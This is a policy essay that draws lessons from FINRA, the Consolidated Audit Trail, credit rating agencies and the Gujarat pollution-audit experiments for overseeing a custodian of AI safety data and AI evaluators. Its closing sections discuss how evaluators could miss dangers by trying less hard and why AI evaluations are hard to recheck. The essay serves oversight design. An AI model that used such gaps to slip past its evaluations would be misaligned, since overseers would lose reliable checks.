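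The funding plan the SEC approved in 2023 let the self-regulators pass all of their CAT costs on to their members, mainly brokers, while keeping control of the system. Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group, sued. On July 25, 2025, the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the plan as arbitrary and capricious. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025) reports that the court objected to letting the self-regulators control the system without bearing its costs, and to the SEC's outdated economic analysis. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the database intact.

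The funding dispute then affected what regulators can see. To cut costs, the SEC allowed the operators to delete data more than five years old and drop some online search tools, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. The SEC said the system's core functions would not suffer. That may be true, but investigators who discover a long-running fraud late will have less data to examine.

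The self-regulators also disagreed with one another. They proposed a new plan that would have barred them from passing their share of the costs on to members, and FINRA (2025) argued that the ban was unlawful because the exchanges had no right to control how FINRA raises money. The SEC later approved a two-year arrangement that divides the cost of each trade equally among the self-regulator and the brokers on each side (*SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association returned to the same appeals court. The libertarian lawyers Berry and Coleman (2026) supported them in May with *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*.

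In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. The SEC would own and run the database, Congress would pay for it, and the exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC or to an operator it chose. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that FINRA, Nasdaq, Citadel and SIFMA had all supported having Congress fund the system. SIFMA suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could still operate it. The SEC will take comments until January 25, 2027, so the self-regulators remain in charge for now.

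FINRA's support counts against the theory that private custodians cling to their information. The holder of a database that is expensive, unpopular and exposed to lawsuits may want to share the burden. Funding from Congress would also give elected officials a reason to ask every year what the CAT is for. It would not reassure investors who fear government surveillance, because the government would become the owner.

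### The charge of leniency

Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement department, has said its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Whistleblowers say FINRA does little about problem brokers at major firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) collects these criticisms and adds a finding from SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

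SLCG's criticism is the easiest of these to check because it rests on public records of complaints, penalties and ties to expelled firms, but it is not conclusive. FINRA's rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff, so an empty list might mean that some firms had removed their riskiest brokers. FINRA also considers information that SLCG could not see. Even so, investors get no warning from an empty list.

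FINRA can point to serious penalties it has imposed. In June 2021 it announced that the trading app Robinhood would pay about $70 million in fines and restitution, then its largest penalty. It also removes firms from the industry. Honigsberg and Jacob listed 36 brokerages with unusually many expungement requests, in absolute numbers or relative to their size or misconduct. FINRA had expelled four of them and terminated the registrations of two more.

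None of those six was among the ten firms with the most requests, which included Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Large firms have more requests because they have more brokers, so this doesn't show favoritism. But expelling small firms doesn't refute the charge that FINRA is soft on large ones. A higher total of fines wouldn't refute it either, because it could reflect either tougher enforcement or more misconduct. A better test would compare the penalties that large and small firms receive for similar violations, adjusted for firm size.

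### Who checks the SEC's supervision

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required GAO to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. GAO's first review, in 2012, found that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance and executive pay. FINRA also did not check whether its existing rules worked, according to InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight*.

ThinkAdvisor's *SEC urged to beef up FINRA oversight* (2015) reported that the SEC still had no specific goals for judging whether its oversight was improving. By 2021 it had performance measures, but GAO found that they mostly recorded tasks, such as holding meetings with FINRA and completing an inspection plan, so the SEC could have met them all without improving anything at FINRA. The SEC also had no written procedure for deciding which of FINRA's deficiencies to follow up, according to InvestmentNews'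 *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*.

The SEC adopted GAO's recommendations in 2022. It began grading its findings by seriousness and set targets for how often FINRA agrees to fix problems, how quickly it does so, and how often inspections of risky areas turn up something significant. GAO reviewed the SEC's oversight again in 2024 and found that it had begun 21 inspections of FINRA's programs in three years. They covered eight of the ten subjects Congress had listed, and other SEC reviews covered the remaining two. The SEC had met its targets for agreement and significant findings but could not evaluate the target for speed, because no finding in 2023 was serious enough to count.

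That could mean FINRA was doing well or that the inspectors were missing the worst problems. The public can't tell which, because the SEC classed its findings about FINRA as sensitive and GAO left them out of the published version. GAO even removed sentences from three paragraphs about planning and performance goals at the SEC's request. The new targets also measure whether FINRA cooperates, which doesn't show whether investors are safer.

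GAO's reviews show that a check can work despite secrecy. Its auditors read the confidential inspection files and recommended changes, which the SEC made. The process took ten years from the first critical review, even though GAO had access and a mandate from Congress.

### Private status, secrecy or weak supervision

FINRA's private status probably explains less than its critics think. Egan and colleagues found the same broad patterns of misconduct among advisers registered with the SEC as among those registered with FINRA. The comparison is limited because most SEC-registered advisers also answer to FINRA, but it gives no sign that direct government regulation prevents repeat offenses. The CAT's troubles also began with a government order. Industry funding remains a plausible reason for low fines, though none of these studies tested it.

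The evidence implicating weak supervision is stronger. The SEC had to approve FINRA's expungement rules and could have imposed stricter ones, so it had enough formal power throughout the years when arbitrators were granting most expungement requests. But according to GAO, it lacked a systematic way to decide which of FINRA's failings mattered and to check whether anyone had corrected them.

Secrecy made FINRA's faults harder to detect. Outsiders could count expungements because the awards stayed public after the complaints were removed. They cannot check FINRA's inspection files or the SEC's findings this way, so the absence of a comparable scandal there is weak evidence that there are no problems. A custodian of AI safety data would have to keep far more secret than FINRA does, but the log of what it receives could also record every finding it deletes or downgrades.

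Firms with money at stake got results faster than investors did. Alpine won its injunction about 19 months after FINRA moved to expel it, and the brokers got the CAT funding plan overturned in roughly two years. Investors waited ten years for the main expungement reforms, even though lawyers were collecting evidence and senators were writing letters on their behalf.

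## Credit rating agencies: what statistical studies found

A credit rating agency gives an opinion, usually as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Unlike self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA, the agencies write no rules for the borrowers they rate and cannot fine anyone, and before 2006 they had little direct supervision. But regulations used their grades to limit what many banks and funds could buy, and for ten years the agencies could receive confidential company information that investors could not. This access makes them the closest parallel in finance to a custodian of AI safety data. Their record is also easier to test than FINRA's, because most grades are public and defaults eventually become known.

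### How private opinions acquired public force

John Moody began grading railroad bonds in 1909, and for two decades investors were free to ignore the grades. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, writes that this changed during the Depression. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at their purchase price but required them to write down lower-rated bonds. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to "recognized rating manuals" for the definition. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues did not meet this standard. Missouri's bankers protested that the government had never before delegated such a judgment to private agencies, and that the agencies' record did not justify it. The Comptroller replied that bank directors were still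 responsible for their own investments, but banks almost entirely stopped buying bonds rated below BBB.

In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. It accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", which at first were Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. The SEC never defined the term or explained how another firm could qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). It recognized four more agencies by 2000, but mergers brought the number back to three. The economist Lawrence White (2009) told the Senate that the category had become a barrier to entry, and that regulation had given the agencies' judgments the force of law.

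Partnoy argues that the agencies were by then selling both information about borrowers and "regulatory licenses", his term for the valuable rights a private body can grant when a regulator makes a rule depend on that body's opinion. He illustrates this with an imaginary company that grades meat. As long as buyers can ignore the grades, the company has to be accurate or nobody will pay for them. Then the Department of Agriculture rules that people may buy only Grade A meat, and lets a few approved companies award the grade. Sellers now need the grade whether or not anyone believes it, and the company can pass meat full of filler as long as the department keeps the company on its approved list.

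The license can be worth a lot of money. When S&P and Moody's downgraded $1.1 billion of Chrysler's debt in 1991, the company's interest costs rose by $38 million a year. Part of that increase may have reflected real doubts about Chrysler, but a company facing such costs would pay for a better rating even if investors learned nothing new from it.

Partnoy's main evidence is timing. The agencies became more important in the 1930s and again after the mid-1970s, when regulators were adopting rules based on ratings, although he thinks the ratings were becoming less informative. Between 1940 and 1973, regulators adopted no major new rules of this kind, and ratings did not become much more important. This fits his theory but doesn't prove it, since bond markets also became more complicated after the 1970s and investors might have wanted more help anyway. In the theoretical model in *Rating Agencies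 in the Face of Regulation*, rules that favor highly rated securities always increase their volume but can make ratings either more or less informative.

### Secrets that only the agencies could receive

Regulation FD, the SEC's fair disclosure rule, took effect on October 23, 2000. It stops American public companies from giving important news privately to investment professionals. Rating agencies had an exemption, so their analysts could still receive private information that stock analysts no longer could.

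Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational effects of regulation FD*, compared how stock prices reacted to rating changes before and after the rule took effect in October 2000. Both downgrades and upgrades moved prices much more afterwards. The recession and the Enron and WorldCom scandals in the later period may have made investors more nervous about downgrades, but that does not explain why upgrades also had a larger effect.

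The agencies did not have to learn anything new for this to happen. In Aghion and Tirole's model, one side's real authority also grows when the other side knows less. Suppose an agency knows the facts 80% of the time and investors know them 50% of the time. The agency in effect decides when it knows the facts and investors don't, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases. If investors lose their private briefings and know the facts only 20% of the time, the agency's share rises to 64%. A custodian of AI safety data could gain influence in the same way if developers stopped briefing officials and outside researchers because they now had a protected channel.

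The exemption also let investors benefit from some of a company's confidential information without seeing it, because an agency could take that information into account and publish only the grade. A custodian that issues no grade would need another way to pass on a warning.

Access like this creates a risk of leaks. In 2009 the SEC alleged that a Moody's analyst had leaked advance news of the Hilton Hotels takeover and that others had traded on it. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires an agency applying for registration to describe its policies for preventing the misuse of nonpublic information.

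Congress ordered the SEC to remove the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The agencies and some lawyers said this would hardly affect their access, since Regulation FD still let companies share information with anyone who had promised to keep it secret. Ali, Li and Kyung tested that prediction with data from 2006 to 2014, in a study summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). After the change, more downgrades came soon after companies announced their earnings, whether the researchers looked at five, ten or thirty days. They concluded that companies were sharing less bad news in private, so the agencies had to wait for the public announcement. Oxford Business Law Blog's *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) gives the same account of the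 study.

This supports the Frontier Model Forum's argument that companies are less candid without a protected channel, but only indirectly, because the researchers observed when downgrades happened, not what companies told the agencies. The same law exposed the agencies to more lawsuits, which gave them another reason to wait until public facts supported a downgrade.

### The mortgage ratings that collapsed

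Before the 2008 crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities and sold them to investors around the world. Many buyers relied on the AAA rating because they could not examine thousands of mortgages themselves. House prices then fell and borrowers defaulted. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted over 2,000 downgrades of these securities in November 2007 alone, and 500 of them fell by more than ten grades. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis affected securities that had been rated AAA.

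Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. The Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* lists too few staff, despite high profits, among the possible causes of these failures.

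The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in its own report the same year that the sudden mass downgrades had been the immediate trigger of the crisis, and that S&P and Moody's had known about rising risks in the mortgage market well before they acted. In 2006 both agencies adopted stricter models for new mortgage securities, but did not use them to retest securities they had already rated. The subcommittee also found that the agencies feared losing business to each other.

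For a custodian of AI safety data, the failure to retest is the most troubling of these findings. The agencies had better methods and most of the data they needed, and outsiders could not easily see that they had not retested. A custodian that learned of a new way around safeguards could also fail to check whether it worked on models it had already reviewed. Congress could make the agencies explain themselves because it could subpoena their emails, but it did so only after the losses.

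### Adjustments beyond the model

The official reports relied heavily on internal documents. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) looked for the same problem in numerical data. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pools loans or bonds and divides the income into slices. Investors in the top slice get their money first, so that slice can earn an AAA grade even if most of the underlying debt could not. The bank that arranges the CDO wants this slice to be as large as possible, because AAA securities are easy to sell.

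Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency frequently approved a larger AAA slice than its main model supported, and it added the most to the CDOs that had done worst in the model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down.

The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. An agency can reasonably reply that it employs analysts to notice things a model misses, but if that explained the adjustments, these CDOs should have performed about as well as their grades implied. Griffin and Tang also had difficulty explaining the adjustments by the factors that might have justified them. These findings are strong evidence that the agency's discretion made its ratings worse, though they don't prove that anyone deliberately sold a false grade.

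Outsiders could do this study because the agency's model produced a definite result and the slice the agency approved was on record. An AI evaluator that discounts a worrying test result may leave no comparable record unless it has to document both the result and its reasons for reaching a different conclusion.

### Payment by issuers

The agencies originally made their money selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* to compare the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower than Moody's. Once S&P charged issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred among bonds with higher expected fees for S&P or lower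 credit quality.

Because both agencies graded the same bonds, differences between the bonds cannot explain the result. Payment by issuers probably raised S&P's grades, but the earlier grades were not necessarily more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before 1974. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, which compares agencies paid by issuers with those paid by investors, cites this study among several that found that the business model affected the average level of ratings. Experiments on how auditors are paid can test accuracy more directly.

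Going back to payment by investors would also have drawbacks. An investor who owns a bond may dislike a downgrade as much as the issuer does, and once a grade is public, people can use it without paying. Payment by users would be even harder to arrange for AI safety data, because the public has the strongest interest in a warning about a biological weapon and cannot buy a subscription to the files.

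### Competition can lower standards

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that more competition was associated with worse corporate bond ratings, although Congress had hoped it would improve ratings. S&P and Moody's had long dominated the market, but Fitch grew into a serious competitor, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. The paper therefore used Fitch's share of ratings in each industry to measure competition. Where that share was larger, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and their grades corresponded less closely to bond yields and were worse at predicting default.

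Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about the industries it entered might have caused the pattern. Bae, Kang and Wang reexamined the question in 2015 and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Competition may therefore have done less damage to corporate ratings than Becker and Milbourn thought.

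The evidence on mortgage products is also mixed, but both studies described here suggest that ratings were too generous. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that slices rated by only one agency, particularly S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This suggests "ratings shopping", in which an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most generous rating. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that AAA slices of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that an agency was more likely to adjust its ratings upward when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. On this account, the agencies loosened their standards to keep clients.

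A second rating is of little use if both agencies are trying to please the same issuer, and AI verifiers chosen by developers would have the same problem. Competing custodians that did not depend on developers for business might still be better than a single custodian, but these studies cannot show whether they would be.

### Removing ratings from the rules

Partnoy proposed taking ratings out of regulations and using bond prices instead. Dodd-Frank adopted the first part in 2010, requiring federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. Regulators then had difficulty finding other measures of risk. Bond prices are available only for debt that people trade, and they can swing wildly in a panic.

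The agencies remained important after the federal rules changed, so their power did not come only from those rules. S&P rated about 77% of the $2.9 trillion of debt in its potential US market in 2024, according to S&P Global's *U.S. Debt Market*. As of March 2024, ten agencies had SEC recognition, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch earned 91% of the revenue. Many investment funds' own rules require ratings, and investors are used to relying on them. A state license may therefore help a private body become dominant, but revoking the license later will not necessarily end that dominance.

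State insurance regulators still use ratings to help determine how much capital insurers must hold. Many of these are now "private letter ratings," which go only to the client and selected investors. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that such ratings made up 42% of the 19,443 securities filings that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners reviewed in 2024, up from 25% of a smaller total the year before. An AI verifier might one day issue similar confidential ratings with regulatory force.

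Even critics of such a system have trouble showing whether it works. The Association's staff found that private ratings, especially those from smaller agencies, were higher on average than their own assessments. Fitch, one of the large agencies, cited the finding in a report on its smaller competitors. KBRA, one of those competitors, objected that the study covered just 109 of 8,152 privately rated securities and that the Association had withdrawn it. Both agencies have a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check it because they can't see the ratings.

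### SEC inspection

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 created a registration system and let the SEC inspect registered agencies. Dodd-Frank added requirements on internal controls, conflicts of interest and publishing past performance.

SEC staff now inspect every registered agency each year and publish a report on the results. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the latest, dated April 2026. These reports generally identify an agency at fault only by its size, so an investor can learn that a large agency broke its own procedures but not which one. Naming the agency would reveal no company's secrets, so this anonymity is a poor precedent for a custodian's overseer.

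The SEC has enforced its rules against at least one small agency. An agency may not rate anything for a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous fiscal year. Egan-Jones asked for an exemption because a single insurance company was about to pass that limit, and the SEC (2026) refused in March. It had granted exemptions to two other small agencies that rated commercial mortgage securities, where there were few issuers, but those agencies had published their ratings. Egan-Jones mostly gives its ratings privately to clients, and the SEC thought this increased the risk of undue influence because outsiders could not easily spot a problem. In 2022, Egan-Jones had settled charges of violating the 10% rule without admitting or denying the findings.

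That same month the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had enough money and managers to rate government debt and asset-backed securities (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). In August the SEC refused to register the agency for those ratings. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to be able to address the SEC's concerns.

Larger agencies have also faced penalties. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities, and to stop rating one major type for a year. But suspending a dominant agency altogether would leave much of the bond market without its usual ratings, so the threat is less believable than it is for Egan-Jones.

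### Greater liability

Until the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the protection in 2010, an SEC rule shielded recognized agencies from being sued as experts when a company quoted their ratings in the official documents for a new bond. The agencies then refused to let companies quote their ratings. SEC rules still required ratings in the documents for publicly sold asset-backed securities, so new sales of these securities stopped. Within days the SEC told Ford's finance company that it would not take action if the ratings were missing, and it later extended this relief indefinitely. The agencies were able to make the law unworkable by withholding their consent, even though they had no formal power over it.

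Dodd-Frank also made it easier to bring fraud claims against the agencies. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law. Afterwards, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings for companies that did not default within a year. Investors also learned less from the agencies' downgrades.

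Dimitrov and colleagues explain this with a theory of reputation by the economist Stephen Morris. If clients suspect an adviser of favoring borrowers, an honest adviser who sees good news may still report bad news to avoid looking biased. The theory predicts a larger effect where an agency has more reputation to protect. Consistent with this, Dimitrov and colleagues found stronger results in industries where Fitch had a small market share and the two older agencies faced less competition.

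The years after the law also followed a severe recession, which might have made agencies more cautious even without the law. Dimitrov and colleagues tried to rule out the business cycle as the cause, but the law took effect for every American agency at the same time, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. The earlier ratings were also a weak standard to compare against. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015) studied bond prices and trading and found that rating changes were not very informative before the crisis.

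A verifier that faced ruin for missing a dangerous AI model, but no penalty for a false alarm, would have good reason to find fault with every model. Its warnings would help little in deciding which models to stop. Liability for concealing a finding or breaking a stated procedure would create less pressure to raise false alarms than liability for every bad outcome.

### The agencies' defense

The agencies say a rating is an opinion about the future and that the First Amendment protects it as it protects a newspaper editorial. This defense has often worked. Orange County, California, sued S&P for about $2 billion over the agency's ratings after going bankrupt in 1994. A federal judge required the county to show that S&P had known its ratings were false or had recklessly disregarded the truth, and the county settled for $140,000.

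The First Amendment defense is weaker for confidential opinions. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to an investment vehicle's ratings because they had gone only to a select group of investors. A custodian that shows its findings to only a few members would have the same problem, since it could not easily claim to be contributing to public debate. The First Amendment also does not protect deliberate fraud. The Justice Department and a group of states sued S&P over its mortgage ratings, and S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle in 2015. Moody's paid nearly $864 million in a similar settlement two years later.

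The agencies also argue that almost nobody predicted how far American house prices would fall, and that their corporate ratings have a good long-term record. Both points have some merit. Partnoy acknowledges that ratings correlate closely with defaults, though he says this is partly because agencies downgrade after bad news is public. Not all agencies welcomed their public role. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, a Moody's executive, warned the SEC that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in the business.

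But it is hard to defend ratings as mere opinions when regulations rely on them. A bank in 1936 could not ignore a rating manual the way someone can ignore a film critic. If a law makes a private judgment compulsory, the body that issues the judgment should have to defend it in a way that a critic does not.

### What applies to a body that sells no grade

An industry body that only circulates warnings issues no ratings, so it cannot inflate them and developers cannot shop for better ones. The studies by Griffin and Tang and by Jiang, Stanford and Xie therefore provide little direct evidence about such a body. Its members could still influence which warnings it sends, how quickly and in what words, and researchers would find this much harder to measure than a rating change from AA to AAA.

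The body could also acquire a regulatory license without issuing grades. If a state treated reporting to it as proof that a developer had taken reasonable care, membership would be valuable even if nobody read the reports. A developer might then pay for the legal protection and care little about the warnings, much as Partnoy's sellers paid for Grade A meat. The state could avoid this by giving no legal benefit for membership alone.

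The evidence on privileged access applies most directly to custodians of AI safety data, because it concerns what an organization knows and does not depend on selling ratings. A custodian's influence should grow if others lose access to the same facts, and the custodian may receive less bad news if it loses its legal protection. A decision to withhold a warning may never face a public test, as a bond rating does when the issuer defaults, so reputation will be an even less reliable check on the custodian than it was on the agencies.

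The SEC's 10% limit would be hard to apply to AI because there are few leading developers. If six developers funded a body equally, each would provide about 17% of its money, and the body would need at least eleven equal funders to stay below the limit. The SEC has made exceptions for concentrated markets, but the exempted agencies published their work. A body that must keep its files secret would need some other protection, such as public funding or a reviewer who can read the files.

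## Field experiments and audit records: when private inspectors report the truth

S&P's grades rose once bond issuers began paying for them, but the rise alone could not show which grades were accurate. Pollution is easier to check, because a second inspector can take another sample from the same chimney. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists used such samples to measure how often private auditors filed false reports for the factories that paid them, and to test whether a different arrangement would make the auditors more honest.

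### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, responding to complaints that government inspections were failing, required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

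The court had foreseen a conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the Board could decertify them for inaccurate reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The Board considered the audit reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

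### Auditors assigned at random

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor from those willing to take part, and the plant had to accept the choice. A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

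The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the rechecks under both systems.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the rechecks exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of plants just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, where only 19% of the rechecks fell. If plants had really been aiming just below the limit, the rechecks would have shown the same cluster. Across all pollutants, 44% of the rechecks were over the limit, compared with about 16% of the auditors' readings, so the auditors were concealing roughly two-thirds of the violations.

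The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while 14% of rechecks fell in that range.

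The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

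Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution noticeably, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The Board's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an accurate report. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

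Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. In 2012 the Board's leaders approved random allocation, preset fees and rechecks, but the changes took effect only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research.

### What random assignment can and cannot show

Plants were assigned to the new rules at random. If they had volunteered, cleaner plants would probably have been more likely to join, and their low pollution would have made the reform look effective even if it did nothing. With random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance before the experiment, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The groups looked similar in most respects, although plants under the new rules were less likely to have one kind of air filter. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given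 year, with similar rates in both groups. The later pollution survey included those plants, so the dirtiest ones could not avoid it by failing to file.

But the plants received all the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which rule made the difference. The sample was too small to test each rule separately, and the rules may work only in combination. For example, an auditor can accept a higher fee without doing better work if nobody rechecks the results, and even an auditor who is rechecked has a reason to be lenient if they still need the plant's business. Reported pollution jumped under the new rules when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. However, every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomized comparison.

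A government that copied only the common pool could not count on reducing false reports by 80%. Debate about AI auditors often focuses on who should pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers payment by insurers, regulator-run pools and industry levies, but recommends none of them because there is so little evidence about how well they work.

### More government inspections achieved little

If private auditors file false reports, the state could send more of its own inspectors. The same team tested this in Gujarat at about the same time. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and chose the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

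The study covered 960 plants, half of which were due for extra inspections. According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), officials deciding on penalties did not know which plants these were. The researchers found no sign that the officials treated the two groups differently once an inspection had found a problem. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the pollution limits, but the letter had no significant effect.

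Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, which had the most to fear from the Board. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the Board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the Board had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

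Neither experiment directly compared private auditors with government inspectors, so these results do not show that private auditors are better. The private audits worked partly because the Board could punish what they revealed. The audit study's pollution figures leave out plants that received extra inspections, so those figures cannot show whether the two reforms work better together.

The inspection study suggests that a reviewer should choose some of a custodian's files at random and others on suspicion. A random sample alone could miss the few serious cases, and a reviewer who followed only suspicions could miss whatever the custodian had hidden well.

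### Who pays for factory audits, and who conducts them

Clothing brands and other large buyers send private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified weeks earlier. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers inside.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. The auditors cited an average of 6.5 violations per audit, of rules on matters such as child labor, working hours and fire safety. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

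Audits that the factory or its agent paid for reported 8% fewer violations than those the buyer paid for. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before cited 4% fewer. Training made a larger difference. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses cited about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Compared with all-male teams, all-female teams cited about 5% more violations and mixed teams cited 7% more. Whether anyone on the team had a graduate degree made no measurable difference.

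This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's because nobody assigned auditors or payment at random. The company said it chose teams mainly by language and availability, which reduces but does not remove the risk of bias. Nobody rechecked the factories, so the true number of violations is unknown. Returning auditors may have grown too friendly with the managers or learned which apparent problems were trivial.

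The 8% difference and the 80% drop in Gujarat measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The buyers usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid could not necessarily choose a lenient auditor. Letting companies choose their auditors may do more harm than making them pay for the audits. Neither study tested this, but it matters for AI because the companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did.

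### Why AI evaluations are harder to recheck

J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, notes that it is generally impossible to observe whether auditors are telling the truth. In Gujarat, the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains that auditors and recheckers there used the same technology and procedures, so the researchers could treat a large, consistent gap between the two sets of readings as evidence of false reporting.

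No equivalent instrument measures whether an AI model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. Evaluators have to decide which harmless tasks can stand in for the real ones, how hard to push the model and how much help is too much, so two honest teams could reach different conclusions. An evaluator who wants to please a developer also doesn't need to invent a number, because trying less hard may be enough to miss the danger.

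Few people could do the rechecking. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the main organizations evaluating the most advanced models have only a few hundred people doing this work. These organizations often specialize. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks. Rotating evaluators is also hard because the field is small and evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems. Each recheck gives another team access to sensitive information, though the team could work on the developer's premises to limit the risk of a leak.

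AI evaluators have one advantage over pollution auditors, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, and Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day. With AI, someone would still have to confirm that the copy was the version customers use, and the result could go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changed the system.

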